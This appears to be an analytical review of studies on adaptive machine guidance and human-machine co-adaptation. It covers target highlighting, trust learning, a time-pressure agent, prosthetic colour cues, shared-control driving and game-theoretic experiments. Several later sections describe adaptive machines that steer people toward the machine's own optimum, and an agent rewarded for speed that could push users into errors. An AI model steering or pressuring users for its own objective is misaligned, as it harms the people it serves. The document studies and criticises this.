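The researchers count guidance as trustworthy only when all four highlighted ships are targets and the same four stay highlighted for at least ten seconds. They call this guidance convergence. When 30 per cent of the ships are targets, four chosen at random would all be targets less than 1 per cent of the time. A guide that is only occasionally right still sends the player after the wrong ships, and its mistakes tend to look plausible. Ten seconds gives the player time to notice the highlights and act on them.

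In the first study, 57 people played without guidance, and the researchers later ran OLIVE on recordings of their rounds. In the second, 46 of them returned to play with live guidance or in a comparison group. The table gives the share of rounds that reached convergence and the average time this took:

| Evidence | Replay, 90-second rounds | Live, 120-second rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shots and brain signals | 96.8%, 28.3 seconds | 99.4%, 74.5 seconds |
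| Shots alone | 79.0%, 37.3 seconds | 97.1%, 76.2 seconds |

Brain signals helped considerably in the replays but made little difference in live play. The researchers think live play gave OLIVE more evidence from shots, which would leave less for the brain signals to add.

The 96.8 per cent is 92 of 95 replayed rounds, and those 95 were about a tenth of the scored rounds that participants played. The researchers write that OLIVE found the targets within the first third of the round in 97 per cent of cases, but 28.3 seconds is an average, so some rounds must have taken longer. In live play, the guidance met the standard only after 62 per cent of the round had passed, on average. Cues could appear as soon as beliefs differed by 0.01, so players may have seen a good deal of guidance before it was trustworthy by the researchers' own definition.

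The replays also tested whether it was worth re-estimating reliability. When OLIVE used both shots and brain signals, weak EEG signals did little harm. It converged in 94 per cent of rounds for people whose brain signals were harder to decode and 100 per cent for the rest. With brain signals alone, it converged in only 36 and 53 per cent, respectively. The benefit of re-estimating was less clear with shots alone, where a version with fixed reliabilities converged in more rounds than the adaptive one, 86.3 per cent against 79.0, but took 59.9 seconds instead of 37.3.

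### When the target changes without warning

In the third study, 45 people who had completed the second study played 200-second rounds. The target changed after 75, 90 or 105 seconds, and neither the player nor OLIVE was notified. The old targets became friendly and flew away, and another type began to attack.

Just after the change, OLIVE's beliefs are still well separated, but they favour the wrong ships. Because OLIVE stays silent only when its beliefs are close together, it can keep giving wrong guidance until new evidence brings them closer together.

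OLIVE recovered in every round, after 53.8 seconds on average with brain signals and 68.5 seconds without them (p = 0.008). Brain signals probably sped up recovery because the EEG response depends on whether the person recognises something they want, not on what it looks like. Once players had worked out the new target, a glance at one could count as evidence before they fired at it. But ships they had already looked at kept their old readings, so new brain evidence had to come from the others.

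The p-value of 0.008 makes the advantage of about 15 seconds look more certain than it is. That value fits a test that treats each round as a separate result, but the rounds came from only 20 people, ten in each group. If each person counted as one data point, the same test statistic would give a p-value of about 0.016, and the statistic itself could change.

Even the faster recovery took about half of the time left after an average change. A player who had learned to follow the highlights late in a round, when they were usually right, would have had good reason to keep following them after a change, before the guide had recovered.

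### Whether players hit more targets

The second and third studies each had four groups: no guidance, OLIVE with shots alone, OLIVE with shots and brain signals, and an oracle that marked true targets. The researchers compared hits per second in the first three and last three rounds. For the third study, they counted only hits on the new target after the change.

| Group | Second study, first to last | Gain | Third study, first to last | Gain |
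|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.112 to 0.126 | 0.014 | 0.209 to 0.233 | 0.024 |
| Shots alone | 0.080 to 0.101 | 0.021 | 0.215 to 0.249 | 0.034 |
| Shots and brain signals | 0.077 to 0.108 | 0.031 | 0.196 to 0.266 | 0.070 |
| Oracle | 0.047 to 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.360 to 0.406 | 0.046 |

The researchers emphasise the gains, and in the second study only the group whose guide learned from both shots and brain signals improved significantly (p = 0.003). But that group finished at 0.108 hits per second, below the unguided players' starting rate of 0.112. Its final rate equals about 13 hits in a two-minute round, compared with 15 for the unguided players at the end of the session.

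As in the cup study, a significant change in only one group doesn't show whether the groups differ, because the researchers tested each gain against zero and not against the other groups' gains. The published figures allow only a rough direct comparison, because the standard errors and p-values don't quite agree. For the second study, comparing the gain with guidance learned from shots and brain signals to the gain without guidance gives a p-value between 0.10 and 0.14, which is weak evidence of a difference.

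The third study gives better support. The same comparison there yields a p-value between 0.01 and 0.03, so the guided players probably improved more than the unguided ones. The comparison with shots alone yields a p-value between 0.07 and 0.12, which leaves the contribution of the brain signals uncertain. But when the researchers compared hits on the new target directly, rather than improvement, only the oracle group did significantly better than the unguided players (p = 0.007). The p-values for OLIVE were 0.122 with brain signals and 0.168 without.

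The gains also have several possible causes. The researchers attribute them to players learning to use the cues, because OLIVE cleared its beliefs about individual ships before each round. But OLIVE kept its virtual prompt and reliability estimates, so it could have improved too. The game also became harder for players who did well, and harder levels had more targets. In the first study, players destroyed 61 per cent of about 24 targets at the hardest level and 73 per cent of nine at the easiest, so they hit about twice as many in the harder rounds. Finally, a group that happens to start with low scores has more room to improve.

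The oracle's group hit the fewest targets in the second study but by far the most in the third. Clutter may explain the poor result in the second study, since the oracle marked every attacking target, sometimes tens of ships at once, while OLIVE fully highlighted only four. However, players with the oracle did not report feeling more overwhelmed, and the third study used the same kind of marking.

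What the players already knew may explain the results better. In the second study, they had seen the target before the round, so the oracle mostly repeated information they had. In the third, the oracle identified the new target at once, while everyone else had to work it out. This fits the argument about overlap in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. It would also explain why OLIVE helped less than the oracle after a change, since OLIVE had to wait for the player to recognise the new target. It doesn't explain why people given correct answers in the second study finished well below people given none (p of about 0.02 from the published figures). The oracle group had eight people, so the study would need to be repeated before anyone relies much on that result.

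### Learning when to follow the guide

Players in the second study trusted the oracle most, giving it an average trust rating of 4.80 out of 7, compared with 3.95 for OLIVE with brain signals. Their trust matched how often the cues were correct but not how many targets the cues helped them hit. Players could easily judge whether the cues were correct, because the colour of the smoke showed at once whether each ship they destroyed had been a target.

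Such feedback was what let people tell good AI advisers from bad ones in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In the third of those experiments, 420 people received advice on four questions and then wrong advice on a fifth, which they had already answered correctly and with confidence. Some had a conversation with the assistant. Others saw only a one-line hint, which is closer to a highlight on a ship. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer:

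| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Feedback also helped people learn how far to rely on a source that gave only hints, so this learning doesn't require a conversation. But a good record also made people easier to mislead when the assistant was later wrong, much as OLIVE's good highlights could mislead a player after the target changed.

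Most research on people working with AI has left out this kind of feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 74 studies and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers during the main task. They measured synergy, in standard deviations, as how much better a person and a machine did together than the better of the two did alone, so a negative value means the pair did worse.

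Average synergy was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.01 to 0.69, so the evidence is tentative. The evidence was stronger where the machine explained its output, with average synergy of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. An explanation may persuade people even when the machine is wrong, and feedback lets them learn which explanations to trust.

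None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Only three of the ten with feedback tracked how people's use of the machine changed from trial to trial. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that directly vary the opportunity to learn. The experiment with wrong advice did this, and it supports their view that feedback affects reliance, but it didn't test whether people and machines do better together than apart.

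Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, followed the learning itself. They had 200 people judge, over 50 trials, whether a program was right, using only the confidence it reported. The program was right half the time, so always agreeing with it gained nothing, and people learned the answer after every trial. For some, the reported confidence was too high or too low. For others it was reversed, so that low confidence meant the program was probably right. Here is how often people judged correctly:

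| Reported confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

They explain the learning with a model much like OLIVE's, but with the person estimating the reliability of the machine. If c is the reported confidence and v is the person's estimate that the program is right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

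where b is the person's general trust in the program and w is how much weight they give its confidence. After each answer, the person adjusts both by a fraction of the error. On average, people began with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so a report of 90 per cent confidence led them to expect a correct answer 89 per cent of the time. If the program then turned out to be wrong and the person corrected both numbers at a rate of 0.2, the next report of 90 per cent would lead them to expect 75.

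People coped well with exaggerated or understated confidence, but 44 per cent of those with the reversed signal never learned to use it well, compared with under 15 per cent in the other groups. OLIVE couldn't have learned it either, since its rules don't allow a source to change direction. This suggests that designers can leave users to correct some errors of scale, as long as a stronger signal always means greater certainty.

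OLIVE's cues don't quite meet that condition, because a full highlight can mean 31 per cent at one moment and 90 per cent at another. Players could still use the time since the start of the round as a guide, and one described shooting alone at first and following the agent later. But players saw smoke only from ships they destroyed, so someone who ignored a highlight usually didn't find out whether it had been right. Li and Steyvers' participants, by contrast, learned the answer on every trial, whatever they had chosen. A player who gave up on OLIVE's cues early would have had little chance to notice them improve.

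## A learning agent that decides when to show time pressure

A highlight in OLIVE's game meant that a ship was probably a target, and the player could check by shooting it. Other signals change how people work without giving them information about the answer. In *Cognitive Exoskeleton*, Xu and Zhang (2025) trained a program to decide, for each arithmetic problem in a series, whether to show a progress bar that creates a sense of urgency.

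For each problem, participants judged whether the difference between two numbers was exactly divisible by a third. With 61, 26 and 4, the answer is no, because the difference is 35, which is not divisible by 4. The bar grew by one unit a second, emptied after five seconds and started again. It looked the same whatever the answer was, and there was no penalty when it filled up. Participants knew this but still tried to answer before it was full.

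A signal informs people if it gives them facts they can use, and influences them if it changes their behaviour in some other way, such as by making them hurry. Many signals do both, but the bar works almost entirely by influence. People can learn how far to rely on a warning of a cold wind by seeing how often it is right. They can't judge the bar this way because it makes no predictions, and so can't give a false alarm. It can still be effective, but finding out requires comparing results on many problems with and without it.

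### Why urgency can help or harm

Time pressure can make people more alert and keep their attention on the task, but it can also distract them or make them anxious. *Age-Related Differences of Individuals' Arithmetic Strategy Utilization* describes one explanation for the harm, which is that anxiety takes up working memory, the limited capacity to hold and use information for a short time. Remembering 35 while dividing it by 4 uses the same capacity as worrying about a bar that shows time pressure.

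People also respond differently to time pressure. *When approximate number acuity predicts math performance* cites evidence that time limits lower the scores of people with high maths anxiety. But Caviola, Carey and colleagues (2017), in *Stress, Time Pressure, Strategy Selection and Math Anxiety in Mathematics*, found only 19 articles on how such pressures affect the way people solve arithmetic problems, and few clear associations.

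The program that controls the bar, here called the timing agent, receives only the person's average response time so far and their ten most recent response times. A bored person and an anxious person may both slow down, and the agent can't tell them apart, though the bar might help one and hurt the other.

### Practising on a simulated person

The timing agent learned by trial and error and took about 50,000 problems to settle on a strategy. Training it with real people would have required 500 participants doing 100 problems each. The agent's early choices would have been close to random, and the researchers would have had to start again whenever they changed its settings.

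Xu and Zhang avoided this by training the agent on a simulated person, a second program that imitates how people respond. They built this second program from about 21,000 answers they had collected for *Modelling human logical reasoning process in dynamic environmental stress with cognitive agents* (2023).

The simulation starts with a neural network that can solve the problems. A second model uses the network's internal activity as a rough description of each problem to predict a person's answer and how long they would take without the bar. The simulation then uses a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. Every 0.2 seconds, the program uses the problem and the current image of the bar to speed up or slow down this build-up.

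Suppose someone would take five seconds to answer without the bar, and the evidence builds up evenly, so each of the 25 steps adds 4 per cent of the evidence needed. If the bar makes every step a quarter larger, each adds 5 per cent, and the person answers after 20 steps, or four seconds.

For each problem, the timing agent's reward was the number of seconds by which the simulated person beat a fixed starting time. The agent also received a bonus at the end of the session if the average response time had fallen by more than 10.5 per cent.

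An agent trained this way may learn the quirks of the simulated person. The simulation's response times were wrong by about 30 per cent on average, or 1.5 seconds for a five-second answer, while the target reduction was only about half a second. Random errors would partly cancel out over thousands of problems. But if the simulated person sped up more than real people do when the bar appeared, the agent would learn to show it too often.

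The simulation also assumes that the bar doesn't make people less accurate, because Xu and Zhang had found no significant effect on accuracy in the earlier data. The agent therefore couldn't learn that hurrying causes mistakes, and its reward wouldn't have penalised them anyway. The simulation ignores how often the bar has already appeared, so the simulated person can't get used to it. Xu and Zhang argue that real people get used to a constant bar, which is one of the main reasons for varying it.

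### Learned timing against random timing

Xu and Zhang then recruited 80 students, 79 of whom provided usable data. Everyone did 100 problems without the bar and another 100 in a session where it sometimes appeared. The trained agent chose when to show the bar to half the students, while the other half saw it at random on about half the problems. Half of each group did the session without the bar first.

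With learned timing, people answered 0.30 seconds (5.3 per cent) faster in the session with the bar than in the one without it, compared with 0.09 seconds (1.1 per cent) faster with random timing (p = 0.014 for the difference between groups). Changes in accuracy and in ratings of attention and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. Attention ratings tended to fall from the first session to the second, whichever one included the bar.

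The study therefore supports the claim that the learned schedule made people faster than the random one. Xu and Zhang don't separately test either schedule against having no bar, but that comparison can be calculated from their published averages and standard deviations. The improvement with learned timing was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). For random timing, the p-value is about 0.07 for the change in seconds and 0.45 for the percentage change, so it's unclear whether the random bar helped.

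It is harder to tell whether adapting to each person made the difference. The agent showed the bar on more than half of the first 20 problems, then cut back sharply and gradually showed it more often again. A fixed schedule with the same pattern might have worked as well. Researchers could test this by showing one participant the bar on the schedule the agent chose for another. If that participant sped up just as much, adapting to the individual's speed would have added nothing.

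The study also had no group that always saw the bar. Xu and Zhang chose random timing for comparison because it had done best in their earlier experiment, whose results were as follows:

| When the bar appeared | People | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | −1.2% |
| On every problem | 9 | −5.4% |
| At random, on half the problems | 7 | −10.5% |
| By a rule based on recent performance | 10 | −3.4% |

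The only significant difference reported between these groups is between random timing and no bar (p = 0.039). The percentages also compare later problems with the first 60 in the same session, when three of the groups were already under their assigned bar conditions, so they measure how much people sped up during the session, not how much the bar helped. A bar that slowed people down at first and then stopped bothering them would score well on this measure. Random timing may therefore have been a weak baseline, and a bar that was always visible might have matched the learned timing.

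The interviews don't settle this either. One participant with random timing found the bar distracting, while one with learned timing said she had grown used to it and become less anxious. Xu and Zhang suggest that the agent had probably learned that the bar causes more anxiety later in a session. But the simulated person had only response times, not anxiety, so the agent can at most have learned when the bar slowed responses.

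The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and deducted a dollar for each wrong answer, while they rewarded the agent only for speed. They found no loss of accuracy in this study, but an agent with the same reward could keep pushing people to hurry in a task where speed does cause mistakes.

### A colour that shows success

A much simpler signal helped people control a device in a study published in *Neuron* in June 2026. EPFL's *A simple color cue helps people learn to use prosthetic devices* describes the study, by Pierre Vassiliadis, Friedhelm Hummel and colleagues at the Swiss university. In five experiments, 106 people, including 18 who had had strokes, squeezed a sensor or tensed their biceps to make a cursor follow a target for seven seconds at a time. During some trials, the target turned green when they were doing well and red when they weren't.

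The target's colour depended on each person's recent performance (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists reveal a simple feedback tweak that could improve human-machine interface control*). For example, if someone's average error was 10 units, an error of 8 would turn the target green. Once their average fell to 7, the same error would turn it red. This kept the task challenging as people improved, but it also meant that someone could see a red target while tracking better than when they had earlier seen a green one.

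The researchers made the task harder by hiding the cursor for about two-thirds of each trial. *Non-invasive stimulation of the human striatum disrupts reinforcement learning of motor skills* describes an earlier experiment with the same kind of task. The cursor stayed visible for the first second, then disappeared for half a second at a time, for a total of 4.5 seconds, while the target remained on the screen.

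The colours improved tracking about three times as much when the cursor was mostly hidden as when it was always visible. In the experiment with biceps control, 40 people felt a device press on their palm in proportion to their muscle activity, and the colours also helped more when the researchers reduced this artificial touch. The colours helped stroke patients when they could see little of the cursor, but made their tracking worse when they could see all of it. The researchers suspect that the colours then overloaded the patients with information they didn't need.

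Unlike the progress bar, the colour gives people information about the task. When the cursor is hidden, a green target is evidence that their current squeeze is about right. The colour adds less when the cursor is visible, because people can already see their error and which way to correct it. That would explain why the colour helped most when people had little other information.

The colour may also influence people by encouraging them. Dolan reports that, with little visual feedback, people mainly repeated muscle commands that had just succeeded, and EPFL reports that people who were more sensitive to reward improved more. The control trials used random colours, but the researchers told participants to ignore them, so the comparison can't separate the information in the colours from the encouragement of seeing green. Giving some people random colours that they believed were real feedback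 would show how much encouragement alone can do.

### When the help is removed

Healthy people who had practised with the cursor mostly hidden kept their improvement after the colours were gone, but stroke patients returned to their earlier level. Some conditions had fewer than 20 practice trials, so longer training might give a different result. In earlier work on motor learning, Vassiliadis and colleagues found that the benefits of practising for a reward persisted the next day, when there was no reward.

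Xu and Zhang did not report whether people stayed faster once the progress bar was gone. Half their participants did the session without the bar after the session with it, so comparing speeds in the no-bar session between the two groups would be a first step toward finding out.

How much this matters depends on the use. A prosthetic hand could show its wearer a colour signal indefinitely, but a stroke patient who trains with a colour signal in a clinic has to manage without it at home.

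Lasting benefits are harder to achieve when a machine does part of the work. In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011) note that patients sometimes make less effort when a robot assists their movements. People can also learn the wrong thing from assisted practice. A driver who turns too late while a program corrects the steering may think the timing was fine.

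Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) designed a form of shared control to reduce this problem in *Proximal State Nudging*. Their program estimates how "learnable" each situation is by taking the person's predicted score with assistance and subtracting their predicted score without it. If a novice would score 90 alone and 92 with help on a straight road, but 40 alone and 80 with help on a tight bend, the straight gets a value of 2 and the bend gets 40. The program guides the driver towards situations with high values while still taking account of performance, and the general method also reduces the program's share of control in those situations.

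This value is highest where help makes the most difference, which may not be where practice teaches the most. Srivastava and colleagues expect low values in situations that are too hard for the learner. But if the program can handle a difficult skid and the novice can't, the value will be high even if the novice has no chance of learning the skill that day.

They tested the method with 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half raced and half practised parallel parking. Within each task, ten people practised with the new method, ten with ordinary shared control, in which the program supplied 80 per cent of the control, and ten alone. Everyone drove unassisted before and after practice. These are the results for the new method:

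| | Racing | Parking |
|---|---|---|
| Skill gained, compared with ordinary shared control | Lap time improved about five times as much | Larger gains, mainly from an unfamiliar starting angle |
| Skill gained, compared with practising alone | Lap time improved less, but control became smoother and closer to an expert's | Larger gains, mainly from an unfamiliar starting angle |
| Collisions during practice, compared with practising alone | Less than half as many | Less than 60 per cent as many |

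Someone who only wanted a faster lap would therefore have done best to practise alone, but would have had more collisions. Collisions matter much more on a real track than in a simulator. In parking, ordinary shared control led to even fewer collisions during practice than the new method, but people learned less from it.

Srivastava and colleagues emphasise that unassisted skill improved up to seven times as much as it did with ordinary shared control. Such a ratio can look impressive when the smaller gain is close to zero. An improvement of 3.5 seconds is seven times an improvement of half a second, but with ten people in each group, either average could easily shift by a second or more.

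The paper presents the method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, the loss of abilities people already have. But the experiments measured how much people learned in about an hour, with the final test right after practice, and the researchers leave long-term retention for later studies. Showing that the method prevents atrophy would require giving skilled drivers weeks of assistance, then comparing their unassisted driving with that of similar drivers who had kept practising alone.

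## What happens when person and machine both keep adapting

Many of the programs described so far had finished learning before people used them. If a program keeps learning, the person has to adapt to something that is also adapting to them. Researchers at the University of Washington have studied this with simple games in which a person moves a control to shrink a shape on a screen while a machine adjusts its own action. The shape's size depends on both actions, but the person can't see the machine's. These games test mutual adaptation, not warnings or messages.

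### Two places where play can settle

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, reduced each side's behaviour to a single number, h for the human and m for the machine. The person's cost is

½(h − 0.1)² − ⅓(h − 0.1)(m − 0.7) + (7/30)(m − 0.7)²

and the machine's cost is

½m² − hm + h²

The person's cost is 0 when h is 0.1 and m is 0.7, while the machine's is 0 when both are 0. Each side controls only one of these numbers, so neither can bring its cost to 0 alone.

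Suppose the person and the machine each repeatedly choose the action that minimizes their own cost, given the other's current action. Setting the slope of each cost to 0 gives a best action of h = m/3 − 2/15 for the person and m = h for the machine. If both start at 0, the person moves to −0.133 and the machine matches it. The person then moves to −0.178 and next to −0.193, with the machine matching each move, until both settle at −0.2. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions where neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own action.

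Each move the person made lowered their cost at that moment, but the machine moved too, and play settled at a point worse for both than the start. The person's cost rose from 0.096 to 0.144, and the machine's rose from 0 to 0.02.

A person who anticipates the machine's response can do better. Since the machine will match h, the person can substitute m = h into their own cost, which becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096 and is lowest at h = 0.2. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side, the leader, picks the action that is best for it given how the other side, the follower, will respond.

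| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

A shortsighted person would leave the Stackelberg equilibrium. If the machine stayed at 0.2, moving to −0.067 would cut the person's cost to 0.044. But the machine would follow, and the cost would rise to 0.108.

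### Slow machines and fast ones

In the first of three experiments, 20 people recruited online tried to keep a bar as short as possible. About 60 times a second, the machine closed a fixed fraction of the gap between its action and the person's. Closing half the gap took about four seconds with a fraction of 0.003 and about a thirtieth of a second with 0.3. At the slowest of the seven settings, the machine's action stayed at −0.2, and at the fastest it matched the person's at once.

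People's actions shifted from the Nash equilibrium with the machine that adapted slowest to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the one that adapted fastest. At both of these speeds, their average action did not differ significantly from the predicted equilibrium but did differ significantly from the other one.

People didn't need to reason about the machine to become leaders. A fast machine has already responded by the time the person looks at the bar, so the bar shows the cost with that response included, and following it leads to 0.2. With a slow machine, the bar first shows what the cost would be if the machine didn't respond. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift with a simulated person who tries slightly different actions and compares the costs after the machine has had time to respond.

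The two extremes are also the easiest cases. A machine fixed at −0.2 doesn't adapt, so that result shows only that people can find the best response to a constant.

### A machine that steers the person

In the second experiment, with 20 other people, the machine estimated how the person's action changed in response to its own and used this estimate to choose its best rule. The theory predicted that play would move to about 0.28 for the person and 0.37 for the machine, where each side's expectations about the other are correct. By the formulas above, this would lower the person's cost from 0.080 to 0.060 and raise the machine's from 0.020 to 0.043. People ended up between the Stackelberg equilibrium and that point, so the machine raised its own cost by modelling its partner.

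The third experiment gave the machine a more effective method. It followed the rule m = L × h, starting with L = 1. It tried two slightly different values of L in successive 20-second trials, compared its own costs, and changed L in the direction that lowered them. The person's best response to such a rule is

h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75)

which is 0.2 when L is 1, but 0 when L is 5/11. At that point the machine's action is 0 too, and it has reached its own optimum.

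After ten rounds, people's actions were close to 0 and not significantly different from it (p = 0.07). The published test statistics fit ten data points instead of the 20 participants listed, so this is weaker evidence of an exact match than it seems. L also remained somewhat above 5/11. But play clearly moved away from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum, and did so again when the researchers changed the machine's starting rule, its optimum, or the form of both cost functions.

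The person's predicted cost rose by a fifth, from 0.080 to 0.096, still well below the 0.144 of the Nash equilibrium. The bar showed the square root of the cost, so it would have been about a tenth taller. The person had made no mistake, because 0 is the best action when the machine follows that rule, and any other action would have made the bar grow.

### A correct map that can mislead

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) extended the first experiment to games in which each side could have two actions. In the main game, 30 people saw only their current cost, shown as the size of a circle. Machines that adapted faster again moved play from the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium and lowered the person's cost. The machine's cost was lowest at a middle speed, where play ended near the machine's optimum.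 A designer who tuned the speed to minimise the machine's cost would therefore choose a different setting from one who tuned it to minimise the person's.

Another 30 people saw a grid of shaded dots around their cursor, with lighter dots where their cost would be lower. The grid was correct for the machine's action at that moment, but it left out how the machine would respond. At the Stackelberg equilibrium in the table, such a grid would show lower costs towards −0.067, although a person who moved there would soon be worse off. The robot arm's learned warnings had the opposite fault. The predictions took the driver's response into account, so the warnings faded.

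With the map, people's actions shifted towards the Nash equilibrium. Their cost was still lower with a fast machine than with a slow one, but it went up at the middle speed. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied more on the map when they couldn't anticipate the machine.

But the map may not be the only cause. The software took 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the map. If the machine adjusted once per sample, as the published procedure implies, it adapted 2.5 times as fast with the circle as with the map. Slower adaptation by the machine also shifts play towards Nash. Repeating the comparison at equal speeds would show how much the map itself contributed.

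### Finding the person's optimum without knowing their cost

A machine can also use its influence to find out what the person wants. An exoskeleton, for example, may be meant to save its wearer energy, but its program doesn't automatically have data on how much energy each movement takes. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) designed a machine that tries to minimize whatever the person is trying to minimize, such as energy use, by observing only the person's actions and its own. It doesn't measure that quantity or try to reconstruct its formula.

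The machine keeps an estimate of the best pair of actions, ĥ and m̂, and follows the rule

m = L(h − ĥ) + m̂

In one trial L is 0, so the machine holds its action at m̂ while the person finds their best response. That response becomes the next ĥ. In the other trial L is 1, so the machine's action moves with the person's. This lets the person steer the machine's action towards a better value, and its final value becomes the next m̂.

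The experiments used the cost ½h² + ½m², which is lowest when both actions are 0. Suppose ĥ is 0 and m̂ is 0.64. When L is 0, the person settles at 0. When L is 1, the machine's action is h + 0.64, and the person does best by moving to −0.32, which brings the machine's action to 0.32. The next round brings the machine's action to 0.16, so the error halves each round.

The estimates stop changing only at a point where a small change in h wouldn't help the person in the first trial and changing h and m together wouldn't help in the second. Changing m alone then wouldn't help either, and if the cost is bowl-shaped, this is the lowest point.

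Eighty people played the version with one action on each side, ten for each of eight starting estimates. Another 60 played three larger versions, 20 in each. The machine's estimates approached the person's optimum in all four versions, and in the simplest version the estimates closely followed the simulations.

The researchers set the cost, displayed it continuously, and let people continue only if they passed checks showing that they could find the best action. Someone wearing an exoskeleton may not notice a small energy saving, or may keep walking in a familiar way after a better one becomes available. The method also needs more trials as the number of actions grows. With two actions on each side, a round took five trials of 25 seconds, so ten rounds took about 21 minutes. With five on each side, a round would take 26 trials.

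Isa and colleagues leave general conditions for convergence to future work, and the method as they set it up doesn't always converge. Suppose the cost is ½h² − 0.7hm + ¼m², which is also lowest at 0. If ĥ starts at 0 and m̂, the estimate of m, starts at 1, the rule moves m̂ to 3 and then to 6.9. Moving m̂ only 30 per cent of the way towards each new value would make the estimates converge, though eventually the error would shrink by only about a tenth each round.

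### What a proof of convergence assumes

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis*, prove that a patient and a rehabilitation robot will settle at a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. The two must take turns adapting, and one must find its best behaviour before the other changes. Both must follow a standard method for evaluating and improving their behaviour. Sensors must measure the relevant states or provide enough data to estimate them, and the information each side lacks must make no difference to its choices.

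A simple example shows why taking turns matters. Suppose a patient and a robot can each move slowly or quickly. They get 2 points if both are quick, 1 if both are slow and 0 if they differ. The patient starts slow and the robot quick. If each switches to match the other at the same time, they still differ, and they can keep swapping forever. If only the patient switches, both are quick and they stay that way. If only the robot switches, both are slow, and they stay at 1 point because neither can do better by switching alone, even though they have the same goal.

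Su and colleagues address this second problem with conditions that leave only one equilibrium, and with less greedy updates that make the better equilibrium more likely when there are several. They tested these ideas in numerical experiments, not on patients. Patients are unlikely to stop adapting while a robot learns, and the researchers found in earlier work that behaviour was more likely to oscillate when both changed at once.

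It is also hard to tell from a stable result what the person has learned. Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, in *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, studied 14 people who steered a cursor by tensing their forearm muscles. A decoder, the program that translated muscle activity into cursor movement, adapted as they used it. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, accepts that the decoder's learning rate affected both performance and observed behaviour, but shows that the study's analysis can't determine how the users themselves adapted.

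Suppose someone tenses by one unit of effort for each centimetre of cursor error, up to a maximum of two units. When errors are around 4 centimetres, fitting a straight line through zero gives half a unit of effort per centimetre. If a better decoder cuts the errors to 1 centimetre, the same fit gives a whole unit per centimetre. The person will seem twice as responsive, though the way they respond to errors hasn't changed. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder, which could help separate the person's response from changes in the situations they face.

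A robot that estimates its user's cost function directly needs a similar check. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that assisted 20 people's wrist movements while estimating their cost functions. One representative participant's estimates levelled off in about 20 seconds. That shows the estimates were stable, but stable estimates can still misdescribe what someone wants.

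### Whose cost goes down

An interface that keeps revising its signals plays a similar game with its user. Suppose a prosthetic hand learns when to sound a warning, and its program loses points for crushed cups but not for dropped ones. It may learn to warn at the slightest pressure. The wearer may respond by gripping so lightly that cups slip but are rarely crushed. If neither side can do better by its own measure by changing alone, the warnings and the grip will both stop changing, even though the wearer is worse off than with a simple beep. None of the games tested this case, but they show that mutual adaptation can lead people to a stable result that serves the machine's objective at their expense.

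A mismatch can arise without hostile design. For example, the agent that controlled the progress bar learned from speed alone, although the researchers told its users to put accuracy first.

The machine's objective can be right even when it conflicts with what the person would choose at that moment. Burden told the University of Washington that a rehabilitation interface could draw out muscle activity that is hard to produce on instruction (Gillam, 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*). A patient trying to save effort might settle on a movement that does little for recovery, and a machine that made this movement less rewarding could help. Its objective would have to reflect recovery, which the effort shown on a screen doesn't measure.

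People in the third experiment couldn't have told from the bar that the machine was steering them, because the bar was already as short as the machine's rule allowed. Comparing it with the bar under the original rule, L = 1, would have shown the difference. For a signal that adapts, the equivalent test is to switch the user to a fixed signal for a while, give them time to readjust, and compare how well they do with each signal by their own measure.
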